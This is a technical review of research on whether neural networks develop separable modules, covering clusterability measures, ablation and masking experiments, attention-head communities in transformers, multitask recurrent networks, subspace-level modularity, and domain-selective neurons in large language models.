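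L1 regularisation penalises the absolute values of weights and L2 regularisation penalises their squares. Their effects on clusterability were erratic. Some networks trained with L2 had n-cuts near zero because a few units had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues replaced these networks with newly trained ones. Networks trained with L1 were far less clusterable than their shuffled copies. However, the copies' very low n-cuts may not reflect good modules, because shuffling may also leave a few units almost disconnected.

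They also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99 of its copies.

The groups seem to come from learning something, since repeated weight updates alone did not produce them. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 such images, networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, meaning they were more clusterable.

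Another experiment tested whether groups form because parts of a network work independently. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version, the digits were different and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. After pruning, the gap between the real and shuffled n-cuts was 0.72 for the addition task and 0.11 for the naming task. With pictures of clothing, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, so the support for this explanation is uneven.

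The result also depends on the number of groups, k. With k = 2, none of the pruned networks had significant groups, probably because the easiest way to cut a layered network in two is straight across, between early and late layers. If all connections were equally strong, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the measured values of 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling weights within layers leaves such a cut unchanged, so comparing a network with its shuffled versions would show no difference.

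The main objection to these results is that a network's groups can be more separate than those in every shuffled copy and still be only weakly separated. In the pruned digit networks, about 74 per cent of a typical group's connection weight goes outside the group, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. Dropout reduces the share only to 70 per cent. For ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet classifiers, the real and shuffled figures are 34.4 and 34.9 per cent. That difference is about 60 standard deviations, because the shuffled copies of such a large network hardly vary, but it is only half a percentage point. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

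The n-cut also depends on details that don't affect what a network computes. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs the same but usually changes the n-cut.

### Whether the groups do anything

Well-separated groups may still have little function. In early ablation tests in the 2020 version, switching off certain groups in a network trained on images of clothing reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than switching off any of 100 random sets of the same size. Many other groups were tiny or had little effect on accuracy. By its own account, the paper provides "almost no understanding of the specific function" of its modules.

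Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this more systematically. They grouped units by either the weights or the correlations between the units' activity, and split any group that spanned several layers into one part per layer. They then compared each part with 19 random sets of the same number of units from the same layer.

In the first test, they ablated each group and scored the fall in accuracy as 2x/(x + μ), where x is the fall from ablating the group and μ is the average fall from ablating the random sets. A group that matters as much as a random set scores 1, one that matters half as much scores 0.67, and one that matters one and a half times as much scores 1.2. Groups based on the weights of the whole network averaged 1.21 in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, but only 0.68 in the smaller VGG network trained on colour photographs.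 Even in the smaller network, unusually many groups reduced accuracy more when ablated than nearly all the random sets did, so clustering can pick out a few important groups even when the typical group matters less than a random set.

The second test was feature visualisation, which uses an optimisation procedure to create an image that excites a whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the units strongly, they probably respond to related features. In the ImageNet classifiers, the images excited weight-based groups roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than random sets. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes of object. When the researchers ablated a group, the damage was often spread more evenly over the classes than when they ablated a random set. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups to study further, since it cannot identify what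 a group does.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to clustering units on the grounds that two computations may pass through the same units but use different weights. They instead search for the weights that a given subtask needs. They freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask that keeps or removes each one. Training the mask rewards good performance on the subtask and penalises each weight kept, so only the necessary weights should remain.

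One network learned to add or multiply two numbers. It used the same input and output units for both operations, and an extra input selected the operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle layers, so the network had specialised to some degree.

Another network had to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The masks for the two sums had little in common, although using the same weights for both would have been more efficient. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on it fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. Removing the weights needed for the second sum left accuracy at 92 per cent on the first and 21 per cent on the second. This is a double dissociation between two sets of weights that both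 do addition, so a double dissociation alone does not show that two parts compute different things. The researchers suggest that networks fail to reuse weights because directing information to a shared module is hard to learn when the same weights must also transform that information.

Networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions showed a similar lack of reuse. Researchers first trained the networks on all the commands, then trained a mask for each network on examples that included "jump" alone but no combinations of it with other words. The masked networks did badly on the missing combinations, although the remaining examples illustrated all the rules they needed. The original networks had evidently stored some combinations in separate weights.

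One weakness of this method is that a mask can find a subnetwork that can do a task even if the full network does it another way. Researchers have found subnetworks that classify images well even in untrained networks with random weights. The addition experiment partly reduces this concern, because removing the weights in the mask made the network worse at computing the corresponding sum.

Csordás and colleagues also found that some weights in image classifiers served a single class. Without the weights needed only for aeroplanes, a network mistook many aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues found almost no specialisation by class, but they tested groups of units chosen by their connections or correlated activity, and weights can serve one class without forming a densely connected group.

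Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped units by function and found more than one way to do so. Suppose two units both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one raises the network's score for 8 while the other lowers its score for 1. The units respond to the same feature but affect the output differently. The researchers trained more than 300 small networks on digits and measured the similarity between units in eight ways. Four measures were "upstream", such as whether two units' activities vary together across images, and four were "downstream", such as whether small changes in two units have similar effects on the output.

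For each measure, they searched for the groups of units that gave the highest Q, calculated from similarities between units instead of connections. Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups, and so did different downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Training made the two kinds of groups only slightly more similar. A neuroscientist who groups cells by their responses is using an upstream measure, and could get quite different groups by looking at what the cells affect.

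Dropout increased Q more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried, especially on the upstream measures. They had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units. They concluded that dropout makes some units near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can substitute when training silences another. This may also explain the effect of dropout on Filan and colleagues' networks, in which case part of their apparent modularity is redundancy.

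### Attention heads in language models

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. Heads pass information to later heads indirectly, by writing to and reading from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each position. To draw a graph of heads, researchers must work out how well the directions one head writes to match those a later head reads from.

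Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this match with

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, R is the matrix that determines what the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes to. In untrained networks, C was at the level expected by chance.

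GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Wang kept only the unusually strong connections between them, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, and the Louvain algorithm divided the resulting graph into five communities. Each community spanned at least eight layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

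Wang then tested whether this community was responsible for copying. The model read 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. An intact model predicts the second half much better than the first, because it can copy. Ablating all 30 heads, by fixing their outputs at their average values, removed 94.7 per cent of this improvement. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the community also contained other heads that contribute to copying, which tests of single heads had missed. Wang repeated the community ablation in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

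This is much better evidence of function than the earlier studies found for groups based on weights alone. But Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known, so the experiment does not establish what the other four do or whether they doubly dissociate from it. The community is also large, with a fifth of all heads, and in the bigger models it can include more than half the heads in a layer.

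In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped attention heads by whether they were active on the same tokens. They compared the resulting communities in GPT-2 small with a known circuit of 26 heads, which the model uses to complete sentences such as "When Ana and Ben went out, Ben gave the keys to" with "Ana". Earlier researchers had sorted these heads into seven roles by intervening on them. The communities only partly matched the roles, with an agreement of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 when Li and colleagues shuffled the roles among the heads.

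Li and colleagues also calculated the strength of the connections between heads from the weights, and found that it poorly predicted which heads were active together. Over the whole network, the correlation between connection strength and shared activity was −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. It was higher in some layers, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of a third model, Pythia-160M. Some groups come from the design of a model rather than from training. In Llama, sets of four heads share part of their weights, and activity was about twice as strongly correlated between heads in the same set as between other heads in the same layer.

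Two studies from 2025 report groups in other parts of language models, but their evidence is weaker. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model with an unusual design, in which a graph with positive modularity (Q) appears in the weights during training. A positive Q is weak evidence of groups, because searching for the best division usually produces a positive Q even in a random graph. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) applied the Louvain algorithm to components of Llama 2 models and found that each community had a distinct mix of skills. This could be true even if every community contributed to every skill, in somewhat different proportions.

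## Units and subspaces in networks trained on several tasks

Connections between units are only a rough guide to how a trained network divides its work. Researchers can look for the division more directly by training one network on several tasks and comparing what each unit does in each task. They can rarely do this with animals because teaching one animal many tasks takes too long.

### Groups of units that serve related tasks

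In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give monkeys. In the simplest task, the network must respond in the direction of a stimulus. In a task called Anti, it must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1 (short for decision-making), two stimuli appear together and the network must choose the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay or a second set of stimuli to ignore. An extra input indicates which task to do, and the network uses the same weights for all 20.

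For each unit and task, Yang's group calculated the task variance, V, which is the variance of the unit's activity across the stimuli in that task. A unit that reacts identically to every stimulus has a task variance of zero, however active it is. The fractional task variance compares two tasks, A and B:

FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A unit with three times as much variance in A as in B scores 0.5.

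For Anti and DM1, most units scored close to 1 or −1, so the two tasks used largely separate units. The scores for DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli were lopsided, with no unit taking part in DM1 alone. This suggests that the delayed task used everything DM1 used and added something for memory. Across all 20 tasks, the units of one typical network formed about 15 clusters.

The researchers also switched off whole groups of units. Two of the tasks presented the same two sets of stimuli, but the network had to ignore a different set in each. Switching off one group ruined performance on the first task and spared the second, and switching off another group did the reverse. A third group, active in both tasks, was necessary for all the decision tasks. The network therefore had a double dissociation between the parts that selected the relevant stimuli, and a shared part that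 made the decision.

Image networks can divide their units in a similar way. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed largely separate systems for the two. Switching off the units that mattered most for one task did much less damage to the other. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

Yang's group found that the number of such clusters depends heavily on the activation function. They trained 256 networks with different designs. Some used softplus, f(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and keeps rising, or the similar ReLU. More than 80 per cent of these formed more than five clusters. Others used tanh, which runs from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends, or rectified tanh, which replaces tanh's negative values with zero. About 80 per cent of these had just two clusters, the fewest the method could return.

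Whether a network learns its tasks together or in sequence also affects how its units specialise. When networks learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protected the weights important for earlier tasks, most units contributed about equally to the two stimulus-selection tasks. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks showed much the same pattern. Clear groups of units in a network trained on all tasks at once are therefore weak evidence for similar groups in an animal that learned its tasks in sequence.

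### Reusable pieces of computation

The clusters raise the question of what they do that several tasks need. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, answered it by studying how the activity of such networks changes over time. Leaving out noise, the activity **h** follows

τ d**h**/dt = −**h** + f(W**h** + W_in **u** + **b**)

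where **u** is the input, W and W_in contain the weights, **b** contains the biases, f is the activation function and τ sets the speed. A fixed point is a pattern of activity for which the right-hand side is zero. If the fixed point is stable, activity near it moves towards it and stays there until the input changes. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because activity settles at one place on the ring and remains there after the stimulus has gone.

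In networks trained on 15 tasks, many of the tasks that required memory of a direction used the same ring of fixed points. To check whether two tasks shared a ring, the researchers changed the input in small steps from one task's instruction to the other's and traced the fixed points. If the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, they counted it as shared. They call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. The test gives stronger evidence that two tasks share a motif than that they do not, because a ring that breaks up on one route between the instructions might move smoothly on another.

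In softplus networks, clusters of units carried out the motifs. One cluster rotated the memory ring so that the output units could read it at response time. Switching this cluster off impaired only tasks with a delayed response, and the network still processed the stimulus almost normally in those tasks. Each module here performs one step of a computation, and a task uses several. The borders between modules are less certain, since the cut-off for dividing units into clusters was arbitrary and the researchers sometimes had to combine two neighbouring clusters to get a clear effect.

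Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could use old motifs for a new task. They trained networks on some tasks, froze all the weights, and then trained only a new instruction input, with one number per unit. The new task was to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one requiring an opposite response and the other requiring memory, learned it about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 others. Networks with no earlier training on opposite responses learned slowly or failed. Osako and colleagues found similar reuse in mice performing a single task. The mice reused some subspaces of activity to process new stimuli and others to hold different types of memory.

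Networks trained on economic choices also group tasks by the computations they need. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that learned five kinds of choice. While the networks received the instruction, four kinds used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth used a nearly perpendicular one, probably because its options appeared one after another, which required memory.

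In the tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks, but the groupings did not line up with particular units. They attribute this to the need to keep conflicting motifs in perpendicular subspaces. If units' activity can't be negative, two patterns of activity are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it can be negative, as in tanh networks, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also perpendicular, even though both patterns use both units. Units whose activity can't be negative could still carry mixed signals as fluctuations around a high baseline, but training penalised high activity in these networks.

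This explanation does not fit all of Yang's results. Rectified tanh units never have negative activations, but most networks that used them still had only two clusters. The levelling-off of the activation curve may also matter, but nobody has fully explained why.

### How the input affects specialisation

Networks trained on the same tasks may or may not develop specialised units, depending on the form of their input. Suppose a shopper wants ripe bananas for a snack now but unripe ones for tomorrow. The right choice depends on the combination of ripeness and purpose, so this is the XOR problem again. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, trained feedforward networks on problems of this type, typically with three features relevant to the choice, two contexts and four irrelevant features.

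The input varied between two extremes. In low-dimensional input, each feature has its own direction, while in high-dimensional input, each direction represents a particular combination of features. One direction might be active only for small, ripe fruit meant for today. When the network was trained on low-dimensional input, its hidden units split into groups, each active in only one context. The input had no such groups, so training must have produced them. With high-dimensional input, the network developed either separate subspaces without separate groups of units or no modular structure, depending on how many tasks it had to learn.

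With low-dimensional input, the hidden layer has to create the combinations that XOR requires, and using one group of units per context is an efficient way to do this. High-dimensional input already contains the combinations, so the network needs to reorganise it less. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) similarly distinguishes "lazy" learning, in which random connections expand the input into many dimensions, from "rich" learning, in which hidden units come to favour the relevant features. Lazy learning is faster, but rich learning is more robust.

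Modular networks learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when the contexts were related to the old ones, but slower when they were unrelated. In a later version of the study, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) argue that their results reconcile the conflicting evidence about groups of neurons in the cortex. That is plausible, but a proper test would have to measure both the dimensionality of the input to each cortical area and the clustering of its neurons.

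### Three levels of modularity

If tanh networks keep their computations in separate subspaces, removing a subspace should damage one task and spare another, even when removing units cannot. Saha and colleagues tested this. They take the activity **h** of a layer and multiply it by a square matrix Q to get a new list of numbers, **z** = Q**h**. They assign one block of **z** to task A, another to task B, and the remainder to a residual for everything else. What counts as a module depends on which matrices they allow:

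- **Permutation:** Q only reorders the units, so each block consists of whole units. This is unit-level modularity.
- **Orthogonal:** QᵀQ = I, which means that Q can rotate the axes but not change lengths or angles. A block may combine many units, as in the sum-and-difference code for colour and shape, but the subspaces must be perpendicular.
- **Bounded invertible:** Q may also stretch and skew the space, so that the subspaces can lie at an angle to each other. Saha and colleagues call this linear modularity.

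Each kind of matrix in the list includes the kinds above it, so a network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels below it.

An example with two units shows what the last level adds. Suppose the units encode colour, *a*, along the direction (1, 0) and shape, *b*, along (0.6, 0.8). Their activities are then *a* + 0.6*b* and 0.8*b*. No rotation gives each quantity its own coordinate, because the directions are not perpendicular. But subtracting 0.75 times the second activity from the first gives *a*, and multiplying the second by 1.25 gives *b*. An experimenter can set *a* to zero in these coordinates and convert back, which leaves the original shape signal, 0.6*b* and 0.8*b*.

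Separating directions with Q can distort the space. Saha and colleagues limit this distortion by limiting Q's condition number, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. Separating two directions at an angle θ requires a condition number of at least cot(θ/2), which is 1 for perpendicular directions, 2 in the example above, and about 11 for directions 10 degrees apart.

For recurrent networks, they train Q together with two linear readouts. One must produce the answers to task A from A's block alone, and the other must do the same for task B. Gradient descent cannot search through permutations directly, so for these they train a version of Q in which each position mixes several units, then round it to the nearest permutation. Training can make a solution worse, so every 100 steps they estimate how much the two ablations would damage their target tasks, and at the end they keep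 the best version.

The test uses new trials. At every time step the researchers multiply the activity by Q, set one block to zero, convert back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They then calculate a double-dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0]

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations are meant to damage, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the tasks they are meant to spare. The index uses the smaller Δ and the larger c, so a good result from one ablation cannot compensate for a poor result from the other.

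### Ablating subspaces in recurrent networks

One experiment used ten tanh networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a signal telling them which to report. These are the average accuracies after separating the two with invertible maps:

| Ablated subspace | Correct on motion | Correct on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
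| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the side effects average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended fall gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is higher than it may seem, because a network that guesses is right half the time, so the index could not exceed about 0.37 unless ablation made the network worse than guessing. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero, whatever the size of the subspaces. Removing the residual harmed both tasks about equally, so the network also relies on computation outside the two subspaces.

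Saha and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which finds the single direction that best predicts each variable. The direction for motion accounted for 77 per cent of its variance and the one for colour for 76 per cent, and the two were nearly perpendicular. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on them, although they carried the information and could have been mistaken for two modules.

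The main experiment returned to Yang's tasks, using 11 of them and concentrating on Anti and DM1. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The indices were:

| How the subspaces were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
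| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks are modular at every level. The tanh networks have almost no unit-level modularity, but a clear double dissociation appears after a rotation, as Driscoll and colleagues had suspected. A response within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct, so random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time and the index could reach nearly 0.8. The tanh networks reach 0.47, so their separation is substantial but incomplete.

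Some tanh units varied more in one task than the other, but removing them damaged the other task enough to cancel the selective effect, which is why the table shows a zero. In the softplus networks, the invertible map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also an allowed invertible map, so the search must have missed a better solution. A low score may therefore mean either that a network has no separate subspaces or that the search did not find them.

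Some pairs of tasks did not separate at any level. DM1 and its delayed version scored at most 0.05 with invertible maps, and so did DM1 and a version with a second set of stimuli to ignore. All three tasks involve the same comparison of two stimuli, so these scores agree with the idea of shared motifs, in which a thoroughly modular network need not have a separate module for each task.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

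Saha and colleagues used a different procedure for networks that other researchers had already trained on images or text. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. Training adjusted Q so that two versions of the same scene had similar values in the content block, and two scenes in the same style had similar values in the style block. For text, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and pairs with the same grammatical structure but different words.

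The researchers used a retrieval test. For each new image, they found the 99 most similar images according to one block and counted how many shared the new image's style or content. The paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments on vision and language models did not remove anything from a working network.

In Swin-Base, a transformer for images, the best permutation barely separated content from style. The style block found only 1.1 times as many images in the same style as the content block. This ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other designs gave similar results, so separable content and style are common in vision networks, but in the ResNet family of image classifiers neither ratio reached 1.3 even with invertible maps.

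The language models were GPT-2 XL and two smaller Pythia models. Each search looked for either one sentence with the same structure as the original among 70 paraphrases, or one paraphrase among 70 sentences with the same structure. With an invertible map of GPT-2 XL, searches using the meaning block found the structural match about 5 per cent as often as searches using the syntax block. Searches using the syntax block found the paraphrase about 21 per cent as often as those using the meaning block. A permutation gave some separation between meaning and syntax in the Pythia models but none in GPT-2 XL.

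The meaning block may be less abstract than its name suggests, because paraphrases often share words. The syntax result is more striking because sentences with the same structure had few words in common. Both blocks also helped predict brain scans of people reading sentences. The meaning block did better than the syntax block, but the model's full activity did better than either. In the visual cortex, the style block better predicted activity in early areas, and the content block better predicted activity in higher ones.

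These results show that the models contain the information in separable form, but not that they process it separately. The motion and colour networks are a good reason not to assume so, because researchers could also read two variables from nearly perpendicular directions in those networks, yet removing those directions made almost no difference.

### Whether the modules are found or manufactured

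The objection that a flexible enough map will find modules anywhere is partly right for invertible maps. Suppose one weighted sum of the units' activities gives a network's estimate of *a*, and another gives its estimate of *b*. As long as the two sets of weights are not multiples of each other, some invertible matrix has both sets as rows and so puts *a* and *b* in different coordinates. Two properties that vary independently and can be read out cleanly will therefore pass a retrieval test if the limit on how much the map can stretch is loose enough. An ablation test is harder to pass because the network's behaviour has to change in the right way.

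As a control for each motion and colour network, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. These had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps in this comparison. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels in the vision experiment also reduced the separation almost to chance.

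Flexibility alone evidently doesn't produce the result. But random maps are a weak comparison for a map chosen by a long search, and a search with shuffled labels has no real signal to find. A harder test is a network that contains two real signals but processes them with shared mechanisms. The failed task pairs come closest to this test. The search used real labels, and the researchers reported the best score from every setting they tried, yet they found almost no dissociation. This is the strongest evidence that the method does not create spurious modules in recurrent networks.

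The corresponding control for vision is weaker. The researchers tried and failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, but the exact content determines the category, so a block that contains all of the content must also contain the category. A more demanding control would use two properties that vary independently but that the network is known to process together.

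Another concern is that some of the vision maps stretched the space heavily, with condition numbers of around 10,000. For two directions, that is enough to separate them when they are only about a hundredth of a degree apart. Such a map can magnify information that may be too faint to affect the rest of the network. Separation also appeared with much smaller condition numbers, so extreme stretching cannot explain all the results, but there is no agreed limit on how much a map may stretch the space.

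The training procedure for the recurrent networks chose the final map partly by how much the ablations damaged their target tasks, which is close to what the index measures. Testing on new trials guards against chance results on particular trials, but the search may still have found directions where a disturbance upsets one task even though the computation takes place elsewhere, perhaps by pushing the network into a state it never normally enters. One could check this by replacing the activity in a subspace with activity from another trial and seeing whether the network then gives that trial's answer.

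Saha and colleagues suggest testing the vision models by removing the content subspace and checking whether the network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

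## Specialised neurons in large language models

Saha and colleagues found that assigning whole units to either syntax or meaning separated the two poorly in the small language models they tested. Syntax and meaning are both parts of language, though, and abilities that differ more might still use different neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose these four because neuroscientists attribute each to a different network in the human brain.

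### Finding the neurons behind an answer

The researchers used six models with publicly available weights, ranging from 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks:

- **Language (8 tasks):** for example, choosing "stand" or "stands" to match a subject, or forming the plural of an invented word.
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program will output.
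- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, whether a rubber duck or an iron chain will float.
- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, how someone feels after winning a competition, or which of two people is the other's boss.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical problems with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it answered both problems correctly. They also dropped any task on which the model got both right in less than 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

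They then looked for the neurons that make the difference between the two answers. The neurons here are feedforward units, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. A direct test would run the model on "86 + 16", reset one neuron to the activity it had on "86 + 15", and see how far the answer moves back towards 101. Repeating this for millions of neurons would take too long, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect for all neurons at once:

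score = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activity just before the answer, and L measures how strongly the model prefers 101 to 102. The derivative ∂L/∂z is how fast this preference changes as z rises. If a neuron's activity is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the alternative, and the derivative is 0.5, its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the derivative were 0, the score would be 0, because the answer would not depend on the neuron. The score would also be 0 if the neuron's activity were the same on both problems, whatever the derivative.

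Attribution patching can miss neurons that support a task as a whole, because it finds neurons that carry the detail on which the two versions differ. For example, a neuron that detects that the problem is an addition has the same activity in both versions, so it gets no score even if the model could not add without it. If the four domains share many of these supporting neurons, the method will make the domains look more separate than they are.

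### How separate the four groups are

For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, overlap was at least 3.5 times as high within domains as across them.

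The researchers also had a clustering algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that the domains are not an arbitrary way to divide the tasks, but it doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups, because the researchers told the algorithm to make four.

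An overlap of 12.9 per cent within domains is low in absolute terms. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with this overlap share about 229, so more than three quarters of one task's top neurons are not among those of a typical other task in its domain. At the 3.0 per cent overlap across domains, the sets share about 58. Two random sets of this size would share about one, so even tasks in different domains share far more top neurons than expected by chance. The separation between domains is clearest among the most important neurons. When the researchers widened the sets to the top 5 per cent for each task, the overlaps were 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them.

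Because attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, the researchers tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, the replacement should push the model towards the wrong answer. The table gives the results by domain, averaged over the six models. All figures are percentages except the accuracy losses, which are in percentage points.

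| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Formal reasoning strongly influences the within-domain figure, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairs. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce that loss to about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant.

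The size of the loss also depends on the type of ablation. Inserting activity from the other version of a problem both removes information and supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average activity instead reduced the within-domain loss from 32.9 to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, from 19.6 to 6.2 for language and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. These losses were still larger than those across domains, so the neurons are selective. But the model usually reached the right answer without them, which suggests that it has other sources for much of the same information.

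In one example of the dissociation, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set its language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical mistakes but correctly wrote that the heated band would pull back more weakly. When they instead set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. They had to ablate the top 5 per cent of neurons here, far more than in the main experiment.

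The evidence that these groups of neurons match human brain networks is weaker than the evidence that the groups are separate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the 46 tasks in a brain scanner, so they hypothesised which network each of these tasks uses. For instance, they assigned judging whether it is rude to open a sibling's package to the network used for thinking about other people's minds. If some of these assignments are wrong, the models could still have four separate groups of neurons, but the groups would match the human networks less closely.

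### Whether the tasks themselves create the groups

Tasks in the same domain often have similar wording and formats, which could produce groups of neurons that have nothing to do with reasoning. To test this possibility, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. The model answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of language pairs but in fewer than 10 per cent of pairs in each reasoning domain, largely because it ranked the same answer higher for both versions. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely distinguishable from chance.

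Han and colleagues conclude that the groups depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks. That may be right, but GPT-2 is not an ideal control. If a model responds the same way to both versions of a problem, attribution patching has little difference to trace, and the scores may be mostly noise. A better comparison would be a model that can solve some of the reasoning tasks but not others.

To control for the meaning of the prompts, the researchers also measured the similarity between tasks in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence means. Clustering the tasks by these similarities matched the domains much less closely than clustering them by neurons. The best result, from sentence embeddings, was an adjusted Rand index of 0.39.

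They also checked whether two tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. Such tasks do, but the size of the effect depends on how prompt similarity is measured. Being in the same domain raised the overlap by 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for three of the measures, but by only 0.14 after controlling for sentence embeddings. The meaning of the prompts therefore seems to explain only part of the grouping.

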